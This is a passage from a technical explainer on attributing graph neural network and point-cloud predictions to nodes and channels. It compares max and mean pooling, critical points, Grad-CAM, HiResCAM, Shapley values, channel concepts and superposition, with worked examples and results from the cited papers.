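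Points outside the critical set have zero contribution, and by the theorem we can delete all of them at once without changing the output. This is a stronger guarantee than a deletion effect of zero for each point separately. A and E each had a deletion effect of zero, but deleting both lowered the logit by 6. A point with zero contribution may still carry evidence, since it may be a close runner-up or an exact copy of a winner, and the theorem no longer applies once a critical point is missing.

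Qi and colleagues also deleted points without regard to the critical set. When half the points were missing, accuracy on ModelNet40, a benchmark of 40 kinds of object, fell by only 2.4% or 3.8%, depending on how they chose the points. In a similar test, the accuracy of VoxNet, which divides space into small cubes, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%. Qi and colleagues attribute PointNet's robustness to its reliance on critical points, but this can't be the whole explanation, because deleting half the points at random will usually remove many critical ones too. Neighbouring points with almost the same values probably took over the channels of the deleted critical points.

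Added points can do more damage. A stray point outside the upper-bound shape supplies the maximum in at least one channel, and possibly in many. PointNet stayed above 80% accuracy when 20% of the points were outliers, but only after training on data with outliers. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Robust Point Cloud Processing through Positional Embedding* that its accuracy can collapse when the outliers are unlike anything in the training data, and they partly blame max pooling. In a graph, one odd node could likewise get a large share of the credit for the prediction.

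For most graph networks, the theorem holds for the final node vectors but not for the input nodes. If we delete an atom that supplies none of the maxima and rerun the network, its neighbours' vectors change, and some of those neighbours may supply maxima. The full version of PointNet also has this problem to some degree. It rotates and rescales the cloud using small networks that take all the points as input, so a point that supplies none of the maxima in the last pooling step can still affect the other points' vectors.

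### Scoring points before pooling

Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, argue that critical points are a poor measure of importance. They prove that if PointNet has $N$ points and $F$ channels, at least $N - F$ points have a gradient of zero, so gradients cannot rank those points against each other. In Qi and colleagues' usual setup, $N$ and $F$ are both 1,024, so this lower bound is zero. Many points can still have zero gradients, because one point can supply the maximum in many channels.

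Their other objection is that critical points become less smooth with finer sampling. If each critical point is marked 1 and every other point 0, two neighbouring points somewhere must have different marks. If neighbours are at most a distance $h$ apart, the slope between those two points is at least $1/h$. Sampling the surface twice as finely doubles this minimum slope, although the object is the same.

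Any yes-or-no marking has this property unless it gives all points the same mark. Contributions are graded, but they have much the same problem, since a channel's whole term is assigned to one point while a nearly identical neighbour gets nothing. The map correctly shows which points supplied the pooled values, but it does not reliably show which parts of the object matter.

Levi and Gilboa's alternative is to score each point before pooling, by adding up the absolute values in its vector:

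$$\text{FBI}(i) = \sum_k |h_{ik}|$$

Feature-based interpretability (FBI) is described as measuring a point's potential to contribute instead of its actual contribution. In the four-node example, A scores 4, C 3, B 2 and D 0, so B now gets credit as a runner-up. But the scores don't add up to the logit, they are the same for every class, and C's evidence against the class looks like evidence for it.

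To compare the methods, they deleted between 10% and 90% of the points, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured accuracy on the 2,468 test objects in ModelNet40. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve. A lower area means the method was better at finding the points the network needed. RPC, GDANet and DGCNN are other point-cloud networks.

| Method | PointNet | RPC | GDANet | DGCNN |
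|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 68.65 | 66.12 | 59.43 | 55.60 |
| Critical points | 64.08 | 61.93 | 57.85 | 51.66 |
| FBI | 39.20 | 43.57 | 40.00 | 41.05 |

Critical points did only slightly better than a random order. Levi and Gilboa suggest that this is because the order becomes random once the whole critical set has been deleted. Another reason is probably that when a point that supplies a maximum is deleted, a neighbouring point supplies the new maximum, whereas FBI gives neighbouring points similar scores and so removes whole regions. The test also used only whether each point was critical, so it doesn't show how contributions weighted by the output layer would have done.

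Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *InfoCons* that critical points don't reflect the classifier that follows the pooling step. With a linear head, the contributions do reflect it, because they include the output weights. A and C are both critical, but one receives 8 and the other −3.

Li and colleagues also question scoring points by the size of their values when the network mixes each point's features with its neighbours', as graph networks do. In PointNet++, a successor of PointNet that mixes features this way, the points with the largest values were not the ones they judged critical. However, they analysed only three points closely, and FBI did well on DGCNN, which also mixes neighbours' features.

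### Two sick neighbours, one explanation

Baldassarre and Azizpour argue against max pooling on graphs. In their infection task, each node is a person who is sick or healthy and may be immune. A sick person infects everyone they have a link to, unless the link is virtual or the other person is immune. The network predicts who will be sick after one step. It takes the maximum inside its message-passing layer, where each node pools its incoming edges, but the arithmetic is the same as for pooling a whole graph.

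Baldassarre and Azizpour tried three explanation methods on a graph in which a healthy person had two sick neighbours. Two of the methods were based on gradients, and the third divided the output into shares as it passed it back through the network. All three found both sick neighbours with sum pooling but only one with max pooling.

They call the max-pooling explanations incomplete, which is fair if the question is what could have caused the infection. A reader who saw only one neighbour highlighted might think that curing that neighbour would have prevented it. But the explanation may still be an entirely correct record of where the pooled values came from.

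Switching to sum pooling to get fuller explanations also changes the model, which can make its predictions better or worse. In another graph, an immune person was surrounded by sick neighbours. The max-pooling network correctly predicted that this person would stay healthy, but the sum-pooling network got it wrong. Baldassarre and Azizpour's explanation is that small contributions from many neighbours can add up to a wrong answer. For predicting solubility, however, max pooling did much worse than sum or mean pooling.

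One existing fix replaces the maximum with an $L_p$ norm when passing credit back. The norm is a smooth function to which every node contributes. Baldassarre and Azizpour warn that this can spread credit to unimportant nodes. With $p = 2$, for example, each node's share is proportional to the square of its value. If two nodes have the value 4 and 32 others have the value 1, the 32 nodes together receive half the credit.

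Baldassarre and Azizpour instead propose searching for nodes that would lead to a similar prediction if they were the maximum, and giving credit only to those. In the four-node example, if B were the maximum in the first channel, the logit would fall from 5.5 to −0.5, so B would get no credit. A node with a value of 3.9 in that channel would give a logit of 5.3 and would probably qualify. This approach still requires deciding how similar the prediction must be and how to divide the credit, and Baldassarre and Azizpour report no test of it.

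*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) introduces SHAPExplainer, an explanation method that still uses winner-takes-all under max pooling. It first computes a SHAP value for each pooled channel, which also works when the output layer is not linear. Under sum pooling, it divides this SHAP value among the nodes in proportion to their values in the channel. Under max pooling, it gives all of it to the node with the highest value in the channel.

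Even with a linear head, the result generally differs from the split above, because SHAP measures each channel relative to its average over a reference dataset. If the maximum of the first channel averaged 3 in that dataset, A would receive 2 × (4 − 3) = 2 instead of 8. The shares then add up to the difference between this logit and the average one. Proszewska and Siddharth then apply a softmax to the node totals, which makes every share positive, so the shares no longer show which nodes counted against the class.

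They tested the method on ProtGNN, a network that takes maxima over sampled parts of the graph. On a synthetic dataset, the method's explanations scored 0.33 for overlap with the known answer, where 1 is a perfect match. Two general-purpose methods scored 0.31 and 0.32. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, the method scored 0.64, and the best alternative scored 0.76. These results provide no evidence that the winner-takes-all rule finds the important nodes better than other methods.

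### Mean and max pooling compared

The deletion effects in this table assume that the other nodes' vectors stay the same.

| | Mean pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Contributions and bias add up to the logit | The same, under any rule for sharing ties |
| Credited nodes | Every node with a non-zero score | At most $d$, if ties are broken |
| Deletion effect | $(\bar s - s_i)/(N-1)$, which depends on the node's distance from the average score | $-\sum w_k(h_{ik} - r_k)$ over the channels the node wins, which depends on its lead over the runners-up |
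| Redundancy (adding an exact copy of a node) | Moves the average score towards that node's score | Leaves the logit unchanged, and the copies tie |

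## Gradient weights when the output layer is not linear

The exact splits so far depend on a linear head, which multiplies each pooled value by a fixed weight and adds the results. Many networks, including most toxicity models, pass the pooled vector through a hidden layer first. A hidden unit typically applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the pooled values, and the ReLU of a sum does not generally equal the sum of the ReLUs. If one atom contributes 3 to the unit and another contributes −2, the unit outputs 1, but applying ReLU to each atom's part separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Each channel also no longer has a single fixed weight, because its effect on the logit can depend on the values of the other channels.

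Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weights with gradients. For each channel, they average the gradient of the logit over all positions in the image, and then use this average as CAM would use the output weight. Pope and colleagues wrote the same method for graphs, with nodes as the positions:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_{ik}} \qquad\qquad L_i = \sum_k \alpha_k h_{ik}$$

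The heat map shows $L_i$ for each node, with negative values set to zero.

Grad-CAM can be used on a trained network without changing or retraining it. Using CAM on VGG-16, an image classifier with several layers after its last feature map, requires replacing those layers and retraining the network, which raised its classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%.

### Where Grad-CAM and CAM agree

With mean pooling and a linear head, the logit is

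$$z = b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_{jk}$$

Each value $h_{ik}$ appears in this sum once, multiplied by $w_k/N$, so its gradient is $w_k/N$ for every node. The average of $N$ equal numbers is that same number, which gives

$$\alpha_k = \frac{w_k}{N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_i = \frac{w\cdot h_i}{N} = \frac{s_i}{N}$$

Before clipping, the Grad-CAM value $L_i$ at the last layer therefore equals the node's contribution, which under mean pooling is the CAM score divided by $N$. With sum pooling, the gradient is $w_k$, so $L_i$ and the contribution both equal the CAM score.

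The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that rescaling the map removes the factor of $N$. The factor still matters in unscaled maps of molecules of different sizes.

The proof covers only the last layer. Pope and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM maps at earlier layers and averaged the maps across layers. At those earlier layers, the gradients pass back through message passing and generally differ from node to node, so averaging the gradients over nodes loses information.

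Under mean pooling, the gradient in each channel is the same for all nodes even when the head is non-linear, because every node influences the logit only through the mean. Any problem with Grad-CAM at the last layer of such a network therefore comes from the head.

### Max pooling breaks the averaging

Under max pooling, Grad-CAM fails even with a linear head. The gradient in channel $k$ is $w_k$ at the node with the largest value and zero at the others. Averaging over the $N$ nodes gives $\alpha_k = w_k/N$, the same as under mean pooling. Grad-CAM then applies this weight to every node, including those whose values max pooling discarded.

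In the four-node example, the weights are 2 and −1, so $\alpha$ is (0.5, −0.25).

| Node | Vector | Grad-CAM | Gradient times value, entry by entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 2 | 8 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | (0, 3) | −0.75 | −3 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.5 | 5 |

Grad-CAM's values add up to 1.5, far below the logit without its bias, which is 5. These are the values Grad-CAM would give if the network used mean pooling. Multiplying them by 4 gives a total of 6, which doesn't match 5 either.

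Grad-CAM can also rank the nodes wrongly. Suppose both output weights are 1 and three nodes have the vectors (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2). The first two nodes supply the maxima, so the third contributes nothing. Grad-CAM still gives the third node the strongest colour, with a value of 1.33 compared with 1 for each of the others.

The last column of the table avoids the averaging. It multiplies each value by its own gradient and then adds over the channels, which recovers the max split:

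$$\sum_k \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_{ik}}\,h_{ik} = \sum_{k:\,i_k=i} w_k h_{ik} = c_i$$

Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed this entry-by-entry product for images in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, and called it HiResCAM. They studied networks that skip pooling and have a separate output weight for every position in every channel. If a channel has weight 1 at half the positions and −1 at the other half, the weights average to zero, so Grad-CAM leaves the channel out of the map. HiResCAM keeps all the terms, and they prove that its map matches the terms of the class score whenever the network ends in a single linear layer. They give no such guarantee for networks with several layers at the end.

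In two networks of this kind trained on photographs, HiResCAM's maps had zero distance from the true terms for every kind of object, as the proof guarantees. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. Yet Grad-CAM was slightly better at outlining the objects, with an average overlap of 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% in one network and 29.4% against 28.9% in the other. People who compared 250 pairs of maps mostly found Grad-CAM's larger and smoother.

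Draelos and Carin argue against ever judging an explanation by its overlap with an object. A network may recognise a train by its tracks, in which case a correct map highlights the tracks and scores badly. The same objection applies to the localisation results that originally supported CAM. Those results are good evidence that the maps locate objects, but only indirect evidence that the maps explain predictions.

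### A ReLU directly after mean pooling

The mildest non-linear head applies ReLU to each pooled mean and then uses ordinary output weights:

$$z = b + \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g_k)$$

In a channel with a positive mean, the ReLU changes nothing, and node $i$'s share is still $w_k h_{ik}/N$. In a channel with a negative mean, the ReLU outputs zero, so the channel adds nothing to the logit. The gradient there is also zero, so multiplying gradients by values still splits the logit exactly. CAM's split is not exact, because its fixed weights still assign nodes shares in the channels that the ReLU sets to zero.

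Suppose a channel has weight 2 and a molecule's two atoms have the values 3 and −2. The mean is 0.5, the channel adds 1 to the logit, and the atoms' shares are 3 and −2. If the second value were −5, the mean would be −1 and both shares would be zero, even though the first atom's vector hadn't changed. With a linear head, the first atom's share would stay at 3 unless the number of atoms changed.

The case arises only when node values can be negative. If the last message-passing layer ends in a ReLU, no mean is below zero, so the extra ReLU has no effect.

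### Two groups that matter only together

Hidden units usually have a bias too, which can act as a threshold. Take a network with sum pooling and the head

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 1)$$

Node A has the vector (1, 0) and node B has (0, 1), so the pooled vector is (1, 1) and the logit is 1. If we set either node's vector to zero, the logit is 0, because the head computes a conjunction of the two.

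At (1, 1) the gradient is 1 in both channels, so multiplying gradient by value gives nodes A and B a contribution of 1 each. Grad-CAM gives the same numbers. The contributions add up to 2, but the logit is 1. The difference of −1 comes from the threshold, which belongs to neither node.

Any head built from linear layers and ReLUs has a similar leftover term. Near a given pooled vector, such a head equals $v\cdot g + c$, where $v$ is the gradient. Gradient times value splits $v\cdot g$ exactly among the nodes but leaves out $c$. We could report $c$ alongside the node values, like the bias of a linear head, but $c$ changes from one molecule to the next. In the conjunction, $c$ is −1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

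Below the threshold, the gradient is also zero. If the two nodes had the values 0.4 and 0.4, the logit would be 0 and the map would be blank, as it would be for a molecule with neither group. The total is right, but the map doesn't show that the molecule is partway to the threshold.

### Shapley values

Shapley values give 0.5 each for the conjunction, which looks fairer. They can also give credit to runners-up under max pooling. They come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might divide what they earn together. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 (Hart, *Shapley Value*, 2008). In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

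Here the players are nodes. Let $v(S)$ be the logit when only the nodes in the set $S$ keep their vectors and a baseline, such as a vector of zeros, replaces the rest. As in the Shapley split of a maximum, the nodes arrive one at a time, and $\phi_i$ is the change in the logit when node $i$ arrives, averaged over all $N!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

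The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the nodes in $S$ come before $i$. In each of the conjunction's two orders, the first node adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each node averages 0.5.

If we switch to max pooling and add a third node, A′, with the same vector as A, the logit is 1 once B and at least one of A and A′ are present. Of the six orders in which the nodes can be added, B raises the logit to 1 in the four where it isn't first. A does so only in the order B, A, A′, and A′ only in the order B, A′, A. The values are 2/3 for B and 1/6 each for A and A′. A and A′ together get less credit than B because either can replace the other.

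The Shapley value is the only attribution rule that meets four conditions. The values add up to $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$, a node that never changes the output gets zero, two nodes with interchangeable effects get the same value, and the values for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' values. The first condition is completeness relative to a baseline.

With mean pooling, a linear head, a zero baseline and $N$ held fixed, node $i$ adds $s_i/N$ to the output regardless of the order in which nodes are added. Its Shapley value therefore equals its node contribution, and the two differ only when the pooling or the head is non-linear.

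The contributions depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline for A were (1, 0), perhaps because nearly every molecule has that group, A would get 0 and B would get 1. The amount of computation is another obstacle, since $N$ nodes have $2^N$ subsets, about a billion for 30 atoms.

Nor do Shapley values show whether the two nodes work together or duplicate each other. Compare the conjunction with a head that outputs $\min(1, g_1+g_2)$, for which either node is enough:

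| Head | Logit at (1, 1) | Gradient times value, each node | Shapley value, each node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either enough | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Gradients overestimate the contributions in the first case and miss them entirely in the second, where the output has levelled off. The Shapley values add up correctly in both cases, but they are identical.

### CAM methods as approximate Shapley values

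Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, connects gradient-weighted maps to Shapley values. Cai treats each position in an image network's feature map as a player and approximates $v(S)$ with a linear function that passes through the actual output and uses the gradient there. In this approximation, each position adds its gradient times its value, regardless of the order in which positions are added, so HiResCAM's map consists of the approximated game's Shapley values. Grad-CAM's map can lack this property because it averages the gradients, except at the layer just before average pooling, where the two methods give the same map.

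This justifies gradient maps only to the extent that the linear approximation holds all the way from the actual vectors down to zero. It fails for the conjunction, where it gives a logit of 1 − 2 = −1 with no nodes. The correct logit is 0, and this error is why the values total 2 instead of 1.

Cai also derives a second-order version, ShapleyCAM, which corrects for curvature. If the head multiplied its inputs, $z = g_1 g_2$, the correction would change the contributions at (1, 1) from 1 each to the correct 0.5 each. It changes nothing for the ReLU conjunction, because a ReLU has no curvature except at its corner. ShapleyCAM still differs from Grad-CAM on ReLU networks, because Cai applies it to the logit plus the log-probability, and the softmax is curved.

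Using the log-probability also cancels any shift common to all classes, because its gradient map is the average difference between the chosen class's map and each class's map, weighted by the class probabilities. But the map approaches zero when the chosen class's probability is close to 1. Cai adds the logit back to prevent this, which makes the map depend on arbitrary shifts again.

On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the gains were small. On the ResNet-50 network, ShapleyCAM scored 78.77 on a combined measure of explanation quality, against 78.64 for Grad-CAM. None of the six measures compares a map with exact Shapley values, and Cai warns that a meaningless map with nearly equal weights everywhere can score almost perfectly on three of them.

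### Interactions beyond the receptive field

To tell "both needed" from "either enough", one has to give values to groups of nodes as well as single ones. The Möbius interaction of a group is what it adds beyond all its smaller subgroups. For two nodes it is

$$m(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

When both nodes are needed, the pair has an interaction of 1 and each node alone has 0. When either node is enough, each node alone has 1 and the pair has −1, which corrects for counting the same output twice. Dividing each group's interaction equally among its members gives the Shapley values, which are 0.5 for each node in both cases.

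In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) compute Shapley interactions between input nodes. To remove an atom, they replace its input features with the average over the molecule, keep the bonds, and rerun the network. They prove that if the pooling and output layer are both linear, a group of atoms has zero interaction unless some node's receptive field contains the whole group.

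A node's final vector doesn't depend on atoms outside its receptive field, so any group that includes such an atom has zero interaction in that vector. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the vectors, so a group's interaction in the prediction is the same weighted sum of its interactions in the vectors. This is zero when no node has the whole group in its receptive field. In a network with two message-passing layers, atoms more than four bonds apart therefore never interact. A linear readout can respond to each of two distant groups separately, but it can't compute their conjunction unless some node has both in its receptive field.

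This also makes exact computation feasible. For one molecule with 30 atoms, the method needed 7,693 runs of the network instead of about a billion. The reduction is smaller with more layers or bonds, because receptive fields are larger.

The theorem doesn't cover max pooling, which isn't linear, and its result can fail there even with a linear head. If two atoms tie for the maximum in a channel, either one alone is enough to produce the pooled value, so the pair has a non-zero interaction however far apart they are.

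Muschalik and colleagues trained a two-layer graph convolutional network with a linear readout, and another with a small two-layer network as its readout, on Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The two models performed comparably, but the non-linear readout produced interactions between atoms that do not all lie within any one receptive field. Values for single atoms and pairs were similar in both models and highlighted the same nitrogen dioxide group, a known cause of mutations.

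This result comes from one architecture on one dataset, so it provides little evidence about how large such interactions usually are. It does show that models with similar accuracy and similar atom-level maps can combine the atoms in different ways. Muschalik and colleagues note that many Shapley-based explanation methods for graph networks assume that interactions beyond the receptive field are negligible. That assumption needs checking whenever the readout is non-linear.

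## Breaking node contributions down by channel

A node's contribution is itself a sum, with one term for each channel. For a network with mean pooling and a linear head, we can lay out all the terms in a table with one row per node and one column per channel. The entry for node $i$ and channel $k$ is

$$\frac{w_k h_{ik}}{N}$$

Each row adds up to a node contribution, and each column adds up to a channel contribution, $w_k g_k$. In the four-node example, the weights are 2 and −1:

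| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Node contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel contribution | 2.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

Adding the bias of 0.5 gives the logit, 2.0. Sum pooling drops the division by $N$. Under max pooling, only the node with the largest value in a channel has a non-zero entry in that channel's column.

### Cancellation within a node

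D contributes nothing because its vector is (0, 0). If its vector were (3, 6) instead, its entries would be 1.5 and −1.5. Its contribution would still be 0, the logit would still be 2.0, and a map of node contributions would look the same. But D would have the largest negative entry in the table, and the channel contributions would be 4 and −2.5. A blank node on the map can therefore have either no evidence or strong positive and negative evidence that cancels out. The sum of the absolute values in D's row distinguishes the two cases, because it is 0 in the first and 3 in the second.

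If the last message-passing layer ends in a ReLU, no node value is negative, so every non-zero entry in a column has the same sign as that channel's weight. Entries can therefore cancel when a row is summed, but not when a column is.

### What single channels detect

To name a column, we need to know what its channel responds to. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) published what they believe is the first study of this in graph networks. They used one network for each of four two-class datasets: MUTAG, PROTEINS, Reddit-Binary (online threads, labelled question-and-answer or discussion) and IMDB-Binary (networks of film actors, labelled action or romance). The Reddit network had graph convolutional layers. The others used the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), in which each node sums its neighbours'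 vectors and passes the result through a small multi-layer network. All four networks had 64 channels, sum pooling and a single linear output layer, so the node-by-channel table is exact for them.

The search starts from a hand-written list of simple properties. For MUTAG, the list includes being an oxygen, being next to two oxygens, and having exactly three neighbours. A program combines these with "and", "or" and "not", keeps the ten best candidates at each step, and looks for the combination that best matches the nodes where a channel is active. Let $C$ be the nodes with the property and $T$ the nodes whose value in the channel is above some threshold. The score on one graph is

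$$\frac{|C\cap T|}{|C\cup T|}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\in C\cap T}h_{ik}}{\sum_i h_{ik}}$$

The first factor measures how much the two sets of nodes overlap. The second is the share of the channel's total value that falls on the nodes in both sets. If four nodes have the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 1.5, and the first two nodes have the property, the score is 2/3 × 7/10, or about 0.47. The program averages the score over all graphs and picks the best threshold. Xuanyuan and colleagues call a channel's best score its interpretability.

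In the MUTAG network, channel 50 detects nitro groups (NO2), which also stood out in Muschalik and colleagues' models, and channel 0 detects carbon rings. Channel 22 appears to detect everything outside the rings and nitro groups, and counts towards "non-mutagenic". Xuanyuan and colleagues draw a map for each channel by multiplying its node values by the gradient of the logit with respect to its pooled value. With a linear head, this gradient is the output weight, so under sum pooling the map is one column of the table.

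In IMDB-Binary, channel entries can cancel within a node. Channel 21 responds to actors with at most seven neighbours and is strong evidence for action, while channel 12 responds to actors with at most five and is strong evidence for romance. An actor with four neighbours activates both channels, so a map of node contributions shows only the difference between the two opposing entries. An actor with six neighbours activates only channel 21. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest that the network separates the genres by subtle differences in the size of small communities, which would be hard to guess from the node contributions alone.

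The quality of the names depends on the list of properties. In *GRAPHTRAIL*, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024) object that the method can't find concepts by itself and doesn't produce a rule for the prediction. If a channel tracks something outside the list, the search still gives it the closest available name. The names also often fit loosely. On MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, more channels scored near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. Neither factor in the score can exceed 1, so a score of 0.5 guarantees only an average overlap of at least one half. Of the nodes that have the property or activate the channel, up to half may meet only one of those conditions.

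Some channels are redundant. At least three in the MUTAG network detect nitro groups, though the descriptions that fit them best differ slightly. Xuanyuan and colleagues attribute the poor results they got from erasure, which measures a channel's importance by removing it, to this redundancy. With a linear head, setting a channel to zero at every node removes exactly that channel's contribution from the logit, even if other channels duplicate it. But the predicted class can stay the same. If three nitro channels each add 2 to the log-odds and everything else adds −1, removing any one of them lowers the total from 5 to 3, and the network still classifies the molecule as mutagenic.

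In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that thresholds on a few channels of the pooled vector often classify graphs about as accurately as the full network. This may be partly because some channels are redundant. A rule built from such thresholds can reproduce the predictions using only one of several nitro channels, so it doesn't list all the terms that the network adds up.

### Weights are not contributions

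Xuanyuan and colleagues measure how much a channel matters for a class by its output weight, which they call its "absolute contribution". The weight is the same for every graph, but the channel's actual contribution is the weight times the pooled value, which depends on the graph. A channel with weight 2 contributes nothing to a molecule in which no atom activates it, and a channel with weight 0.1 contributes 5 if its pooled value is 50.

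The output weight also has no natural scale. If we change the previous layer's weights so that all of a channel's values are 10 times larger, and divide the channel's output weight by 10, the network computes the same logit for every graph. The channel's contributions also stay the same, but its "importance" as measured by the output weight falls by a factor of ten.

The numbers printed beside the example graphs in the published figures seem to be contributions rather than weights, because they change from graph to graph and a weight would not. For one Reddit channel, Xuanyuan and colleagues give 14.78 for question-and-answer and −5.08 for discussion in one graph, 5.70 and −1.96 in a second, and 2.22 and −0.76 in a third. The ratio between the classes stays at about −2.9, as expected if two fixed weights multiply a changing pooled value.

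Some channels add to the logits of both classes. In the IMDB network, channels that detect actors with many neighbours have positive weights for both action and romance. If those weights are 0.9 and 0.4 and the pooled value is 10, the channel adds 9 to the action logit and 4 to the romance logit, but only the difference of 5 affects the probabilities. As with node maps, subtracting one class's table from the other's removes the shared part.

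Their second measure of importance deals with this. It takes the variance of a channel's contributions across the $r$ classes and averages it over all graphs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\text{importance}(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{G\in\mathcal{D}}\mathrm{Var}\bigl(w_{1k}\,g_k,\dots,w_{rk}\,g_k\bigr)$$

With two classes, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference, or 6.25 in the example. Squaring removes the sign, so the measure doesn't show which class a channel favours. It can also be high for a channel that shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every graph and so acts as a bias.

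Across ten MUTAG networks and ten Reddit networks, the most important channels by this measure had interpretability scores of around 0.5. These were not the channels with the most reliable names, but Xuanyuan and colleagues found no negative correlation between importance and interpretability, and they consider 0.5 good enough for a useful explanation.

### Longer training lowers interpretability

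Xuanyuan and colleagues also trained networks for between 1 and 400 epochs (passes through the training data) and found that the average interpretability of the networks' final channels generally fell with longer training. MUTAG networks trained for 100 and 400 epochs had the same test accuracy but clearly different interpretability. On Reddit-Binary, accuracy improved over the first 50 epochs with little loss of interpretability. After that, interpretability dropped sharply and accuracy barely changed.

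They suggest a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but later in training, interpretability seems to fall without a gain in accuracy. The score is also limited here because it measures agreement with short combinations of simple properties. It falls if a channel comes to mix unrelated properties, but also if the channel learns one coherent pattern that the list can't express. A barely trained network may score well just because its random weights pass on simple properties such as the number of neighbours. Channels can also be clear after long training, as in the MUTAG network with the nitro and ring channels, which had trained for 850 epochs.

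### When features don't line up with channels

Unrelated properties can share a channel because a network has more features to represent than channels. This sharing is usually called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in small artificial networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that channels can have mixed meanings even when there is plenty of room, if the features are rotated relative to the channels. For instance, a network with two channels could represent oxygen as (1, 1) and charge as (1, −1). The two features are at right angles and easy to tell apart, but both channels respond to both features.

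With mean or sum pooling, a network can split the same node contributions across channels in different ways, including into larger entries that partly cancel. In the four-node example, replacing the first channel with the sum of the two channels, keeping the second, and changing the output weights to 2 and −3 leaves every node contribution and every prediction the same, since $2(h_1+h_2)-3h_2 = 2h_1-h_2$. But C's entries change from 0 and −0.75 to 1.5 and −2.25. If the last layer has no ReLU, a network of the same size can use either pair of channels. Max pooling removes this freedom, because the maximum of a sum is generally not the sum of the maxima.

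Pertl and colleagues measured how features share space in graph networks, using two artificial datasets in which they knew the relevant features. In PAIRWISE, each graph is a chain of 20 nodes, and each node has one of 16 types or is blank. The network must predict which types occur on two adjacent nodes. In CONJUNCTION, the graphs contain rings of three to six nodes joined by paths, and each node's only input feature is its number of neighbours. One label is true if the graph contains both a triangle and a hexagon, and the other is true if it contains both a square and a pentagon.

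The direction representing each feature was the weight vector of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a node's vector whether the node has that feature, such as being inside a triangle. For pooled vectors, the directions came from probes or from the average vector of each class.

They then computed two measures for a set of $k$ directions. The superposition index divides the number of features by the number of dimensions that the directions effectively use:

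$$\text{SI} = \frac{k}{\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)}, \qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how far the set of directions extends along each of its independent axes. Four features have an index of 1 if they use four axes equally, and an index of 2 if they use only two axes equally.

The other measure, Welch-normalised overlap, shows how tightly the directions crowd together within the $d$ dimensions they use. It starts from the squared cosine between each pair, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles. With $\overline{\cos^2}$ for the average over pairs, the formula simplifies to

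$$\text{WNO}=\frac{\overline{\cos^2}-\mu^2}{1/d-\mu^2}, \qquad \mu^2=\max\left(0,\ \frac{k-d}{d(k-1)}\right)$$

Here $\mu^2$ is the lowest average that $k$ directions can reach in $d$ dimensions, and $1/d$ is the average for random directions. The result is 0 for the best possible arrangement and 1 for a random one.

On PAIRWISE, Pertl and colleagues found that overlap fell as the number of channels increased, rose when it was close to the number of features, and then fell again. In wide networks, the pooled features came close to the best arrangement, but the node-level features often stayed at the random level or worse. The node-level result matters for the node-by-channel table because the table's entries come from the node vectors.

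CONJUNCTION shows that overlap can occur even when channels aren't scarce. Each network had three layers of 16 channels and only four ring sizes to detect, yet node-level overlap was usually above the random level, including in many accurate networks. Rings of similar size often shared a direction, most commonly triangles with squares and pentagons with hexagons. Pertl and colleagues explain this by message passing, which detects rings through walks that return to their starting node, so detectors for similar ring sizes reuse much of the same computation.

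### Does max pooling separate features?

Pertl and colleagues trained each architecture on CONJUNCTION with 250 random seeds and compared mean pooling with max pooling. The table gives the percentage of runs in which at least one pair of ring sizes had an absolute cosine above 0.9. The GAT network uses attention to weight each node's neighbours.

| Architecture | Node level, mean | Node level, max | Graph level, mean | Graph level, max |
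|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional | 87.8% | 78.8% | 44.9% | 20.2% |
| GIN | 44.4% | 41.2% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| GAT | 64.1% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 12.2% |

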